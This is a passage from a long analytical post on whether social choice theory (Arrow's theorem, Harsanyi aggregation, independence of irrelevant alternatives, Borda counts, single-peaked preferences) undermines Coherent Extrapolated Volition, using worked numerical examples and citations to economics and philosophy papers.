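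Sen objected that a real argument for adding utilities should fix the weights without looking at the utilities first. Mongin therefore proved a version that covers every profile of vNM preferences and includes IIA for utilities. In that version the weights are the same for every profile, but if people's scales aren't comparable, all the weight must go to one person, as his dictatorship result showed. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) therefore treats the single-profile theorem as harmless and attributes the problem to the condition resembling IIA.

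So a programmer can accept Harsanyi's theorem without worrying about Arrow's, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. In the fruit example, *w* is the value of giving Ann her favourite fruit and Bob his least favourite, and a programmer would want guidance on how to set it. Harsanyi thought that anyone who meets his conditions has to act as if they could compare people's utilities, even if they lack the facts to do it properly. The same goes for the machine, because whatever it chooses will imply some exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bob's.

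Sen's second objection was that vNM utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being, because they dislike risk. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. Adding utilities therefore favours the equal outcome, even though total well-being is the same in both. Sen concluded that Harsanyi's theorems show how to represent a group's preferences but establish little about ethics. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply with a formal argument. They start from a ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities, and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum.

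This dispute matters less for CEV than for utilitarianism, because CEV is supposed to follow what people want rather than maximise their well-being. But it undermines the claim in AlexMennen's post that equality is good only because people are averse to risk. How much risk Ann would accept in her own life is a separate question from how much inequality she would accept between other people.

### Paperclips, staples and a coin

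Wei Dai doubted that a fair machine could be vNM-rational. In his example, one agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function, but for staples. Without the machine they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. Wei Dai suggested that the machine shouldn't leave anyone worse off, in expectation, than if nobody had built it.

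Paperclips for certain would reduce the staple-lover's expected utility from 0.3 to 0, and staples for certain would do the same to the paperclip-lover. A fair coin toss would raise both to 0.5. So the machine has to prefer the toss to either certain outcome. But a vNM-rational machine maximises expected utility, so it can't rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes.

A machine that adds utilities with equal weights gives all three options a total of 1, so it might toss the coin, but only to break the tie. If the paperclip-lover's weight is 1.01 instead of 1, paperclips score 1.01 and the toss scores 1.005. The machine then makes paperclips, and the staple-lover gets nothing because of a 1% difference in weight.

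Another commenter gave a more everyday version, with six people and a slice of pie that can't be cut. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fair, but if one person likes pie slightly more than the others do, adding utilities gives that person the slice every time.

The replies to Wei Dai went in several directions:

- *Some people ought to lose.* A kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave would be worse off if the machine freed the slave, and that is no reason to leave the slave where he is. Wei Dai answered that CEV is partly a bargain. People who expect to lose may try to shut the project down, and the programmers don't get to choose who has the power to do so.
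- *Nobody needs to know in advance.* Everyone can benefit in expectation from a machine that will make some people worse off, if they can't tell who those people will be. Wei Dai agreed, but thought this had to hold even for someone who knew every detail of the design. Otherwise people would study the design and oppose it if they found themselves on the losing side.
- *Toss the coin first.* Yudkowsky had proposed making the machine's utility function depend on a coin toss. After the toss, the machine wants only paperclips or only staples and is perfectly vNM-rational. Before the toss, each agent has an even chance. The objection to this was that it looked like a hack, because the two agents have to work out the fair compromise for themselves and the machine only carries it out.

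The coin toss solves the problem as Wei Dai posed it, and a programmer who needed a working design could reasonably use it. But someone has to choose the odds. An even chance seems right for two agents in identical positions. If one had a 50% chance of winning the fight and the other 10%, the right odds would be much less clear, and choosing them would raise the same difficulty as choosing the weights did.

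The example is also unusually harsh, because 45% paperclips is worth nothing to an agent who needs 90%. Suppose instead that each agent's utility is the square root of their share of the universe. An even split then gives each agent about 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving everything to one agent still totals 1. The even split now has the highest total, and small changes in the weights move the boundary only a little. Human wishes are probably more like this, at least for things that people can divide.

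### The weights can decide the outcome

If nothing outside people's preferences fixes the weights, the machine could calculate them from the preferences by normalising everyone's scale in the same way. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different futures. Suppose Ann and Bob have these utilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
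| Total, with each person's range set to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, with each person's standard deviation set to 1 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Ann's and Bob's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so under the first method the machine just adds them, and B wins.

The second method divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from their average. Ann's standard deviation is about 0.42, because three of her four numbers are close together, and Bob's is 0.5. This gives Ann's numbers a weight of about 2.38 and Bob's a weight of 2, so A wins. A beats B whenever Ann's weight is more than about 1.11 times Bob's. The ratio is 1 under the first method and about 1.19 under the second.

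Each method applies one formula to everyone, so neither is biased in any simple sense. Greaves and Lederman cite an argument by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord that equalising the variance is better, but that argument is about how to weigh rival moral theories when you are unsure which is true. Without a similar argument for people's wishes, choosing either method looks arbitrary.

Greaves and Lederman have two further objections to setting the range to 1. Kate may care far more than John about which flavour of ice cream they get, but if flavours are the only options, the method gives them an equal stake. Including every conceivable option makes the equal stake less obviously wrong, but it requires a definite list of them, and it isn't clear that there is one.

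The standard deviation is even more sensitive to the list. If D becomes unavailable, B beats A by 2.34 to 2.22, although D was the worst option for both Ann and Bob. If the machine instead counts D as two slightly different futures, Ann's weight rises from 1.19 to 1.25 times Bob's. A programmer would have to decide how finely to divide the futures that nobody wants, and that decision could determine which future the machine selects.

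Any such method also violates IIA, as happened when Ana came to loathe sushi. To keep IIA, the machine needs a unit of utility that doesn't depend on the list of options.

### Firing rates and noticeable differences

In 2011 Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, proposed using firing rates, which would meet this requirement because a machine could add them without reference to any other option. A later commenter guessed that he had taken the idea from two pages of Paul Glimcher's textbook *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* that define "subjective value" and "utility". Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, suspected a dangerous oversimplification and urged Muehlhauser to submit the claim to a peer-reviewed journal, saying it would get an enormous number of citations if economists took it seriously.

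One difficulty is that neurons that respond to the value of a reward tend to adjust their firing to the range of rewards on offer. Researchers disagree about how much this affects choices, and an attempt to replicate one prominent result failed. But suppose the neurons adjusted completely, so that they always fired 0 times per second for the worst option and 50 times for the best. Ann choosing between two ice creams and Bob choosing whether to keep his home would then show the same difference in firing. Although the unit would be physical, using it would amount to setting everyone's range to 1, with the same result as for Kate and John. Partial adjustment would distort the comparison less, but the machine would still have to correct for it.

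Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that identifying well-being with a firing rate rules out the possibility that the same physical change matters more in some circumstances than in others. This problem would remain even if neurons didn't adapt. So would Wei Dai's moral objection from 2011, because faster neurons don't entitle anyone to more say.

Economists have considered another natural unit, the smallest difference a person can notice. Francis Edgeworth suggested it in 1881, and Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that ordinary data on consumers' choices are enough to apply it. If Ann can tell apart 20 steps between her worst option and her best, and Bob only 10, her range counts for twice as much as his. In the example above, A would score 20 and B 2 + 10 = 12.

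This has the advantage of using people's behavior rather than their anatomy. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, it favors the more sensitive person. A wine expert who can tell similar bottles apart would outweigh someone who enjoys wine just as much but can't.

### Asking people to compare lives

A machine could also let people set the exchange rate between their utilities. Most of us have views on whether one life is better than another. Greaves and Lederman give the example that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the gap was bigger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child.

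Economists and philosophers have tried to build a common scale from judgements like these, using *extended preferences*. Ordinary preferences are between states of the world, while extended preferences are between positions, such as being Agnes and eating meat or being Brandon and eating meat. Each position combines a person with a state. A single ranking of these positions is enough to tell whether Agnes is better off than Brandon. If someone also has vNM preferences between gambles on the positions, the resulting utilities may provide comparable units too.

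Harsanyi believed that everybody has the same underlying extended preferences, in which case the machine could get the scale from any one person. Greaves and Lederman, like most recent writers on the subject, think that people differ, for example over whether they would rather be a monk or a surgeon. The machine then has to combine their rankings of lives to get one scale, which raises Arrow's problem again.

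The most cautious approach would call one life better than another only if nobody disagrees. This rule hardly ever gives an answer. If even one informed and rational person thinks education is a curse, the machine can't rank an educated life above an otherwise identical uneducated one.

Greaves and Lederman then prove that more ambitious rules have the same defect. They require weak Pareto, IIA, transitive strict rankings, a reasonably diverse set of possible preferences, and a form of equal treatment that still lets Annie's opinion count for more when the question is about her own life. The rule doesn't have to rank every pair of lives or handle every possible profile. On any sufficiently varied set of lives, these conditions give every person a veto, which means that if anyone prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second life above the first.

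The proof begins like Arrow's, but Arrow's step of splitting a decisive group in two depends on the rule comparing every pair. Without that, the decisive group shrinks only to an *oligarchy*, which may have more than one member. An oligarchy gets its way when its members agree, and each member has a veto. There can be only one, because if there were two, someone who belonged to only one could veto what the other had decided. If the oligarchy left anybody out, equal treatment would mean that swapping an outsider with a member produced a second oligarchy, which is impossible. So the oligarchy includes everyone.

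Greaves and Lederman advise supporters of extended preferences to give up IIA, though they expect the approach to fail for other reasons. For CEV, the result means letting extrapolated humanity set the exchange rate doesn't solve the programmer's problem. Extrapolated people might agree about lives more than we do. If they didn't, the machine would need a rule for combining their views about lives before it had a scale for combining their wishes about the future.

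## Reply three: drop independence of irrelevant alternatives

A CEV programmer could also reject premise 4 of the objection by giving up IIA, as Greaves and Lederman advise. Arrow's proof then fails, and *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* treats this as easier to accept than giving up transitivity. The drawback is that people's opinions of a third future can determine which of the other two ranks higher.

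### Two rules that break the condition

Here is the Borda count, the flatmates' points rule, before and after two people change their minds about C:

| | Three people | Two people | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After | A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |

B leads at first, and then A does, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

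Another rule sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adds:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cid | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.75 | 0 |

B wins because Bob would lose 0.3 by getting A, while Ann and Cid would lose only 0.25 between them by getting B. If we remove C and reset the scales, everyone's favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0, so A wins by 2 to 1. Cid now has as much say as Bob, even though he hardly cares which of the two he gets.

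That is a failure of menu independence, but the rule also breaks IIA. Suppose C stays available and Ann comes to like it a little more, moving it from 0 to 0.25 on her old scale. Her new scale must put C at 0, which lowers B from 0.8 to about 0.73. B's total falls to 2.68, and A wins with 2.7.

### What a third option can tell the machine

In the Borda example, the two people who changed their minds had originally put C between B and A. That may be a sign that they strongly preferred B to A.

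Maskin (2024) proves this in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Suppose a person's utilities for three options, A, B and C, are 10, 6 and 0, but we don't know which option has which utility. We learn only that the person prefers B to A. If C ranks between them, B must be 10 and A must be 0, so the gap is 10. If C ranks below both, the gap is 4, and if C ranks above both, it is 6. The same reasoning works for any three numbers, as long as every way of assigning them to the options is equally likely.

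Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition than IIA. It lets the collective ranking of two options depend on how many others each person ranks between them, as well as on which one each person prefers. He shows that only the Borda count meets this condition and several more that nearly every standard voting rule satisfies, such as treating all people alike and all options alike.

This is a good reason to reject IIA when rankings are all we have, but a weaker reason to build the Borda count into CEV. Maskin relies on rankings because he knows of no experiment, apart from offering gambles, that would verify how strong a person's preferences are, and gambles measure attitudes to risk. A machine with a model of Ann's mind might be able to measure the gap directly instead of guessing it from where she puts C.

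Such a machine would still need a common unit for Ann's gaps and Bob's, and a third option can help with that too. In the abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) quote the view that to say one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x*, we have to look at how both people compare these options with others. They show that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions lead to exactly one rule, which is to scale each person's utilities to a range of 1 and add them. The main change, they explain, is to weaken IIA so that the collective ranking can reflect the strength of people's preferences. So dropping IIA can supply the common unit that the previous reply lacked, although people may still dispute whether it is the right one.

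The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a different argument, based on fairness, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. In state S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. In state T, Bob has given Ann one apple and one orange. Both want more fruit, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S.

Suppose Ann and Bob both think the two baskets in S are equally good. Then neither envies the other in S, but in T both would rather have Ann's basket, so S seems fairer. If they instead think the two baskets in T are equally good, both would rather have Bob's basket in S, and T seems fairer. Under IIA, a rule can't rank S first in one case and T first in the other, because Ann's and Bob's preferences between S and T are the same in both. Only their feelings about swapping baskets have changed, and the swap is a third option.

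In 1963 Arrow defended IIA by arguing that social judgements should rest on observable behavior, and that we can't observe people's preferences among unavailable options. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames this kind of thinking on logical positivism and calls imposing IIA on ethical judgements "an unfortunate idea". Arrow's argument has little force for CEV, because CEV already requires the machine to work out what people would want in situations they have never faced. Greaves and Lederman know of no positive argument for IIA that applies to their problem of combining people's views about lives.

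### Paying to prevent an outcome

Yudkowsky gave a moral argument against the condition in his 2013 comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. He imagined an auction in which every participant has the same amount of money, so that nobody can become a utility monster. He saw no obvious reason to let people pay to bring about an option but not to prevent one. If they can pay to prevent options, a losing option may still affect the result, because somebody spent money to stop it.

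He didn't specify the auction's rules, so suppose Ann, Bob and Cid have ten tokens each. They can spend tokens for or against any option, and the option with the highest net total wins. Ann prefers A to B. Bob prefers B to A, but is saving four tokens for another decision, so he puts six on B. If only A and B are available, Ann puts ten on A, and A wins.

Adding C can change the winner from A to B, even though C doesn't win. C horrifies Ann and is the only thing Cid cares about, so he puts ten tokens on it. Every token Ann moves from supporting A to opposing C lowers both totals by one, so the best she can do for A is a tie with C. If she won't risk a tie, she can use five tokens to oppose C, which leaves it with five, and B wins with six.

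Yudkowsky thought that removing a losing option can, and morally should, affect what people have to pay. He was describing a failure of menu independence, but the auction also violates IIA. If Cid lost interest in C, A would win again, although nobody's preference between A and B would have changed.

It seems reasonable that Ann should have less influence over A and B after using half of her tokens to avoid something she dreads. But Bob gets his way because Cid wants something horrible, so the auction also gives Bob a reason to encourage people like Cid. Equal budgets prevent utility monsters, but they don't prevent this. The auction is best taken as a counterexample to the word "must" in premise 4, since it breaks IIA for a reason that many people would accept.

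### Who draws up the list?

A rule that satisfies IIA can compare A and B without knowing what else is on the list. The machine would lose this practical advantage if it dropped IIA, and somebody would have to decide which futures to list and how finely to divide them.

In elections, a losing candidate who causes this problem by changing the winner is called a *spoiler*. In Maskin's example from the 2016 Republican primaries, Trump is the first choice of 40% of voters, Kasich of 35% and Rubio of 25%. Trump wins if only first choices count, but Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump, so Kasich would win a two-way race against Trump with 60%. Maskin shows that his weaker condition also prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of some people's rankings to the top. In the earlier example, seven voters used the Borda count to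 choose B, and would have chosen A if C had dropped out. Maskin's definition doesn't cover that case, because C affected the result from the middle of three people's rankings.

Dividing an option more finely can also change the winner. Suppose five people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A leads B by 10 points to 9. Now list C as two slightly different futures, C₁ and C₂, which everybody ranks in that order:

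| | Five people | Two people | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C listed once | A, B, C | B, C, A | 10 | 9 |
| C listed twice | A, B, C₁, C₂ | B, C₁, C₂, A | 15 | 16 |

B now wins, although five of the seven people rank A first and nobody ranks C first. The futures C₁ and C₂ might differ only in the colour of a lamp post. Each further copy of C increases B's lead by two points, so a programmer could make that lead as large as they liked. This also undermines Maskin's argument from evidence. A third option between B and A is evidence of a large gap between them only if it could equally well have been ranked anywhere else, and we learn almost nothing new from the position of a copy.

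Setting everyone's range to 1 avoids this problem, because a copy of C doesn't change anybody's best or worst option. But adding one extreme option can still greatly change how much influence each person has. Suppose the list for Ann, Bob and Cid gains a future H, a kind of hell. On their old scales, H is −99 for Ann and −1 for each of the others. After the machine resets the scales, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002 for Ann, but only from 0.3 to 0.15 for Bob. Ann loses nearly all her influence over every ordinary decision because she fears hell more than the others do.

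A natural answer is to fix one list of all possible futures and score them only once. This restores menu independence but not IIA, and it makes Ann's problem permanent, because the list includes every hell anyone could think of.

The programmer would also have to settle what counts as a possible future, and Greaves and Lederman warn that this question may have no definite answer. If the list covers whatever the machine could bring about, it will grow as the machine becomes more capable, and the ranking of the old options may change. If the list covers everything conceivable, it is probably infinite. The Borda count doesn't work on an infinite list, since there may be infinitely many futures between A and B. Setting the range to 1 works only if everyone's utilities have an upper and a lower limit. If Ann thinks each extra century of happy life is worth as much as the last, her utilities have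 no upper limit, and the machine can't put them on the scale.

Some LessWrong users have looked for a better scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining several utility functions, reports that IIA fails for all the normalisations it compares. A later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, proposes one that doesn't depend on how anyone labels or counts the options. This method uses a lottery that picks one person at random and follows their wishes. Each person's unit is the difference in utility, for them, between their favourite option and the lottery.

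In the first example with Ann, Bob and Cid, the lottery would give A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Ann's unit is therefore a third of her gap between A and B, so that gap is worth 3 on her new scale. Cid's gap is also worth 3, and Bob's is worth 1.5. A beats B 6 to 1.5. Listing C a hundred times makes no difference, because it is nobody's favourite and never comes up in the lottery.

But this method also discards the strengths of their preferences. Cid's gap was a quarter of Ann's on the old scale and now equals it. When everyone's favourite is one of the same two options, the method ranks those two by majority vote. It solves the problem of copies, but in such cases it loses the information that made dropping IIA attractive.

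### Only one profile is real

A defender of CEV might say that this concedes too much, because the machine will extrapolate one humanity with one profile of volitions, and IIA only constrains how a rule's results relate across different profiles.

Economists debated this long before CEV. In 1952 Ian Little objected that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new social ordering but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson made the same objection when he defended the social welfare function that he and Abram Bergson developed. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 ways if we allow ties, and Samuelson wrote in 1967 that only one of those patterns was needed.

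Kemp and Ng (1976), in *On the Existence of Social Welfare Functions*, and Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, answered him with impossibility theorems for a single profile. In place of IIA, they used *neutrality*. If each person ranks *x* against *y* in the same way as they rank *z* against *w*, neutrality requires the collective ranking to treat the two pairs alike. For example, if Ann gets her way against Bob on one pair, she must also get her way on every other pair where they disagree in the same way.

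The theorem also requires people to disagree in enough different ways. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) state the condition in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*: for every possible pattern of preferences over three imaginary options, the actual profile must contain three real options that people rank in that pattern. If it does, any complete and transitive collective ranking that meets neutrality and weak Pareto has a dictator.

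Feldman and Serrano (2008) give a short proof for two people in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. The proof needs the stronger Pareto condition that Mongin used. Suppose Ann ranks three options in the order A, B, C and Bob ranks them C, A, B.

- If the collective ranking puts A above C, Ann has won a disagreement. By neutrality she wins every disagreement, so she is a dictator.
- If it puts C above A, the same reasoning makes Bob a dictator.
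- If it puts A and C level, we can use the fact that both people prefer A to B, so A is above B. C is therefore above B too. But Ann prefers B to C, so Bob has won a disagreement and is a dictator.

A dictator in a single profile can be harmless. If everyone has the same preferences, for example, everyone is a dictator. But when people disagree in every possible way, the dictator gets their way on some pair of options that everyone else ranks the opposite way.

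Parks's version of the theorem requires so much disagreement that there must be at least 3ⁿ options for *n* people. That is 27 for three people and a number with about 3.8 billion digits for eight billion people. Feldman and Serrano need far fewer options. They strengthen neutrality so that if *x* beats *y*, any option with at least as much support against its rival must win too. They then need a suitable pattern of disagreement only for groups that already have power, and three options can be enough for three people. So a CEV programmer can't dismiss the single-profile theorems just by arguing that there are too few possible futures.

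### Samuelson's chocolates

Samuelson rejected neutrality in 1977, calling it "gratuitous" and "monstrously 'unreasonable'". In his example, two people are dividing 100 chocolates, and each wants all of them. If the first person has all 100, it seems better to give one to the second. But then neutrality requires giving the second person the next one as well, because the disagreement has the same form, with the first person against and the second in favour. This continues until the second person has all the chocolates.

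Feldman and Serrano give two replies. The first is that society could consider all the divisions equally good, which is consistent with neutrality. The second is that majority voting is also neutral, as is any other procedure that counts preferences without weighing them, so we shouldn't abandon neutrality lightly. Neither reply is very convincing here. A machine that ranked giving everything to one person as equal to every other division would serve humanity poorly. Majority voting is a bad way to divide chocolates because it ignores the difference between the first chocolate and the hundredth.

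The example also counts against IIA. Arrow doesn't assume neutrality, but the first half of his proof comes close to deriving it by showing that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose the second person gets the first chocolate despite the first person's objection, and would get it whatever the two of them thought of other divisions. By Arrow's argument, the second person then gets their way on everything. Sen pointed out that anyone who objects to neutrality and to the axioms that lead to it has to question the multi-profile theorems too. Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that Samuelson condemned neutrality but still praised Arrow's independence condition.

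Samuelson wanted room for an ethical observer's views about equality, whereas CEV is supposed to leave such views to the people it serves, so neutrality might still seem right for CEV. But Fleurbaey and Mongin show that neutrality combines two ideas: that only people's utilities matter, and that only the order of each person's utilities matters. A defender of CEV can accept the first and reject the second.

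Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share of the chocolates, so it already runs from 0 to 1. Adding gives these totals:

| Division | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 1.095 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 1 and 99 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.095 |
| 0 and 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The machine takes chocolates from the person who has them all until the split is even. It uses only what the two people want, but it breaks neutrality because it considers how much they want it.

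A rule can do something similar even with rankings alone. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe one, based on earlier work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. For each person, it uses the fraction of all the goods that they would consider as good as their own share, and it ranks divisions by the lowest fraction. Suppose there are ten apples and ten oranges. Ann likes every piece of fruit equally and has four apples and two oranges. Three apples and three oranges would be just as good for her, so her fraction is 30%. Bob thinks an orange is worth three apples and has the remaining six apples and eight oranges, which for him are as good as 75% of everything. This division scores 30%, so it ranks below an even split, which would give both of them 50%.

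This rule has no dictator and doesn't compare one person's utility with another's. It breaks IIA because it compares each person's share with bundles nobody will get. It is a counterexample to the claim that rankings can never be enough, but it needs a stock of goods to divide. It is hard to see what "30% of everything" would mean when people disagree about laws, or about whether chimpanzees should count.

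### Why other profiles still matter

Samuelson was right to reject neutrality, so the single-profile theorems don't refute CEV. But the claim that only one profile is real doesn't help CEV much either. The programmer still has to write the rule in advance, so the code has to cover many profiles even if the machine runs it only once. Sen made a similar point about Samuelson, who had said that the one profile could be any profile. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and call the number of profiles a red herring. The real dispute is whether a rule's results for different profiles have to fit together as IIA requires.

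Greaves and Lederman consider a last way of avoiding this, in which each possible world has its own rule covering only that world's profile. They answer that we can collect these rules into one "master" rule, and that any good reason for imposing IIA would apply to that rule too. So a defender of CEV has to argue that IIA is a bad requirement, as Maskin and Fleurbaey do, and can't simply say that it has no effect.

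Other profiles also matter because the machine can't be sure exactly which profile is real, given the unpredictability that Yudkowsky called spread. If the machine sets everyone's range to 1, a mistake about how Ann feels about C can switch its choice from B to A, even if it has measured everyone's feelings about A and B perfectly. In that example the totals were 2.7 and 2.75, so the mistake would do little harm by the rule's own measure. A mistake about how much Ann fears hell could do far more harm, since it would change her influence over everything else the machine decides.

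## Reply four: values converge under extrapolation

Arrow's proof assumes a rule that can handle every possible profile, including those with a Condorcet cycle. A defender of CEV can answer that extrapolated people would never produce the troublesome profiles. If people knew more, thought for longer and had grown up together, they might agree enough for majority voting to give a transitive ranking every time. The rule would then have to work only for the profiles that extrapolation can produce. This reply denies premise 5 of the objection, unrestricted domain.

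The reply keeps IIA and doesn't require a common scale of utility, but it relies on a prediction about people that nobody can prove from axioms.

### Why wishes might converge

Yudkowsky himself predicted convergence in 2004, when answering a question about how the machine would force people's volitions to agree. He wrote that it wouldn't, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, but he thought there were "nonobvious reasons" to expect agreement. One is that hatreds cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

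He also listed four sources of disagreement that extrapolation might remove: mistaken guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, impulses that would matter less to the people we wish we were, and decisions we wouldn't want our volitions to include. Some LessWrong users went further and believed that all human brains share one moral architecture, so people who agreed on the facts and reasoned well would reach the same moral judgements. Others thought this was plainly false.

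The 2011 post by lukeprog assumes that this prediction fails, since its simulated people agree about the facts but still want different things. The post doesn't argue that preferences would stay different, but it is right that Aumann's theorem wouldn't make them converge, because the theorem concerns only beliefs. Ana and Dev can agree exactly how a curry will taste and still want different dinners. Qiaochu Yuan, commenting on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, doubted that the theorem was very relevant to humans even for beliefs.

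So better information and reasoning deal with only the first two of Yudkowsky's four sources. The other two depend on what kind of people we wish to be, and those wishes may also differ.

### How much agreement is enough

If everyone had the same ranking, the collective ranking could copy it. But Christian List, a philosopher who works on social choice, points out that we can avoid Condorcet's and Arrow's problems with less than unanimity.

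Majority preferences can't form a cycle if more than two-thirds of people take the same side on every pair of options. Suppose more than two-thirds prefer A to B, and more than two-thirds prefer B to C. Then more than a third hold both preferences, and therefore prefer A to C. Since the losing side on any pair has less than a third, A must beat C.

Yudkowsky imagined a machine that was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. If that many people agreed on how to rank every pair of futures, there would be no majority cycles. But 20 futures make 190 pairs, and one closely contested pair can be enough to create a cycle.

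People can also disagree far more than this if they disagree along a single dimension. Suppose the five flatmates have settled on curry and now have to choose how hot to order it:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Mild | Medium | Hot | Very hot |
| Ben | Medium | Hot | Very hot | Mild |
| Cleo | Hot | Medium | Mild | Very hot |
| Dev | Hot | Very hot | Medium | Mild |
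| Eve | Very hot | Hot | Medium | Mild |

No two flatmates have the same ranking, and every option is somebody's favourite. But the profile is *single-peaked*, which means we can put the options in one order, here from mild to very hot, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Cleo, whose favourite is hot, has to prefer medium to mild. She can rank medium and very hot either way, because they are on opposite sides of her favourite.

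The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people can't produce a cycle when their preferences are single-peaked. For example, if the flatmates line up by their favourites, from mildest to hottest, Cleo, whose favourite is hot, is in the middle. If the group votes between hot and anything milder, Cleo, Dev and Eve all choose hot. If it votes between hot and very hot, everyone but Eve chooses hot. So Cleo's favourite beats every other option.

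With hot off the list, the rankings are still single-peaked and the favourite of the flatmate now in the middle is medium, so medium beats the other remaining options. Repeating the step gives the collective ranking hot, medium, very hot, mild. None of the five flatmates has this ranking, but each option beats everything below it, so there is no cycle.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same result to a different problem, ranking AI models by several measures of performance. It proves that majority voting on single-peaked profiles is complete and transitive and satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship. With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive, but adding one tie-breaking voter whose ranking is single-peaked on the same ordering fixes this.

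Single-peakedness still excludes a great deal. Once we fix the order of *k* options, only 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the *k*! possible rankings are single-peaked. That is 8 of 24 for four options, and about one in 4.6 trillion for 20.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker condition due to Sen. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences meet it because nobody ranks the middle option last. So do the preferences of people who either love or hate A, and therefore never rank it between B and C. The Condorcet cycle fails it because every option appears in every position.

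### When a lot of agreement isn't enough

Suppose three people rank 20 futures. They all put the same 17 at the bottom in the same order, but they rank the top three ABC, BCA and CAB. They all agree on 187 of the 190 pairs, or about 98%, but majority voting still produces a cycle among the top three, which are the best candidates for the machine to choose.

If people could have any rankings of those three, Arrow's proof would still apply to them. Any rule that met his other conditions would let one person dictate the order of A, B and C. The agreement about the other 17 would still be useful, since weak Pareto stops the machine from choosing any of them. How useful depends on what A, B and C are. They might be three pleasant worlds that differ in their details, or the only three in which some group survives.

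Counting how many people share a dimension can also mislead, because a tiny third group can complete a cycle when two large camps are almost equal. Suppose 49 people rank the options ABC, 49 rank them BCA, and 2 rank them CAB. The first 98 people's preferences are single-peaked if we put B in the middle. Yet A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

People may even share all their values and still form a cycle if they weigh those values slightly differently. Suppose everyone agrees that three things matter, and agrees how well each future does on them:

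| | Safety | Freedom | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ana gives safety three times the weight she gives each of the other two values, freedom and variety. Ben does the same for freedom, and Cleo for variety. Ana's totals are 12 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, so she ranks the futures A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. The majorities therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

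Now let their values converge until each of them gives their favourite consideration only 1% extra weight. Ana's totals become 6.03, 6.02 and 6.01. The cycle is still there, but getting C instead of A now lowers Ana's total by only 0.02 points, down from 4. Convergence can therefore make a cycle almost harmless without removing it, which seems a better reason to hope for convergence than the reply's claim that cycles won't arise. However, this argument relies on strengths of preference, which premise 2 excludes.

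### What a weekend of discussion does

No one has extrapolated anyone's volition, so the nearest evidence comes from people who rank options, discuss the question with others, and then rank the options again. Such discussion is a little like Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together".

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses data from nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups under neutral moderators, question experts with competing views, and then answer the interview questions again.

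For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order that fitted the most people, and measured the proportion whose rankings were single-peaked on it. They also sorted the issues by how much public attention each had already received:

| Attention before the poll | Number of issues | Single-peaked before | Single-peaked after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
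| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
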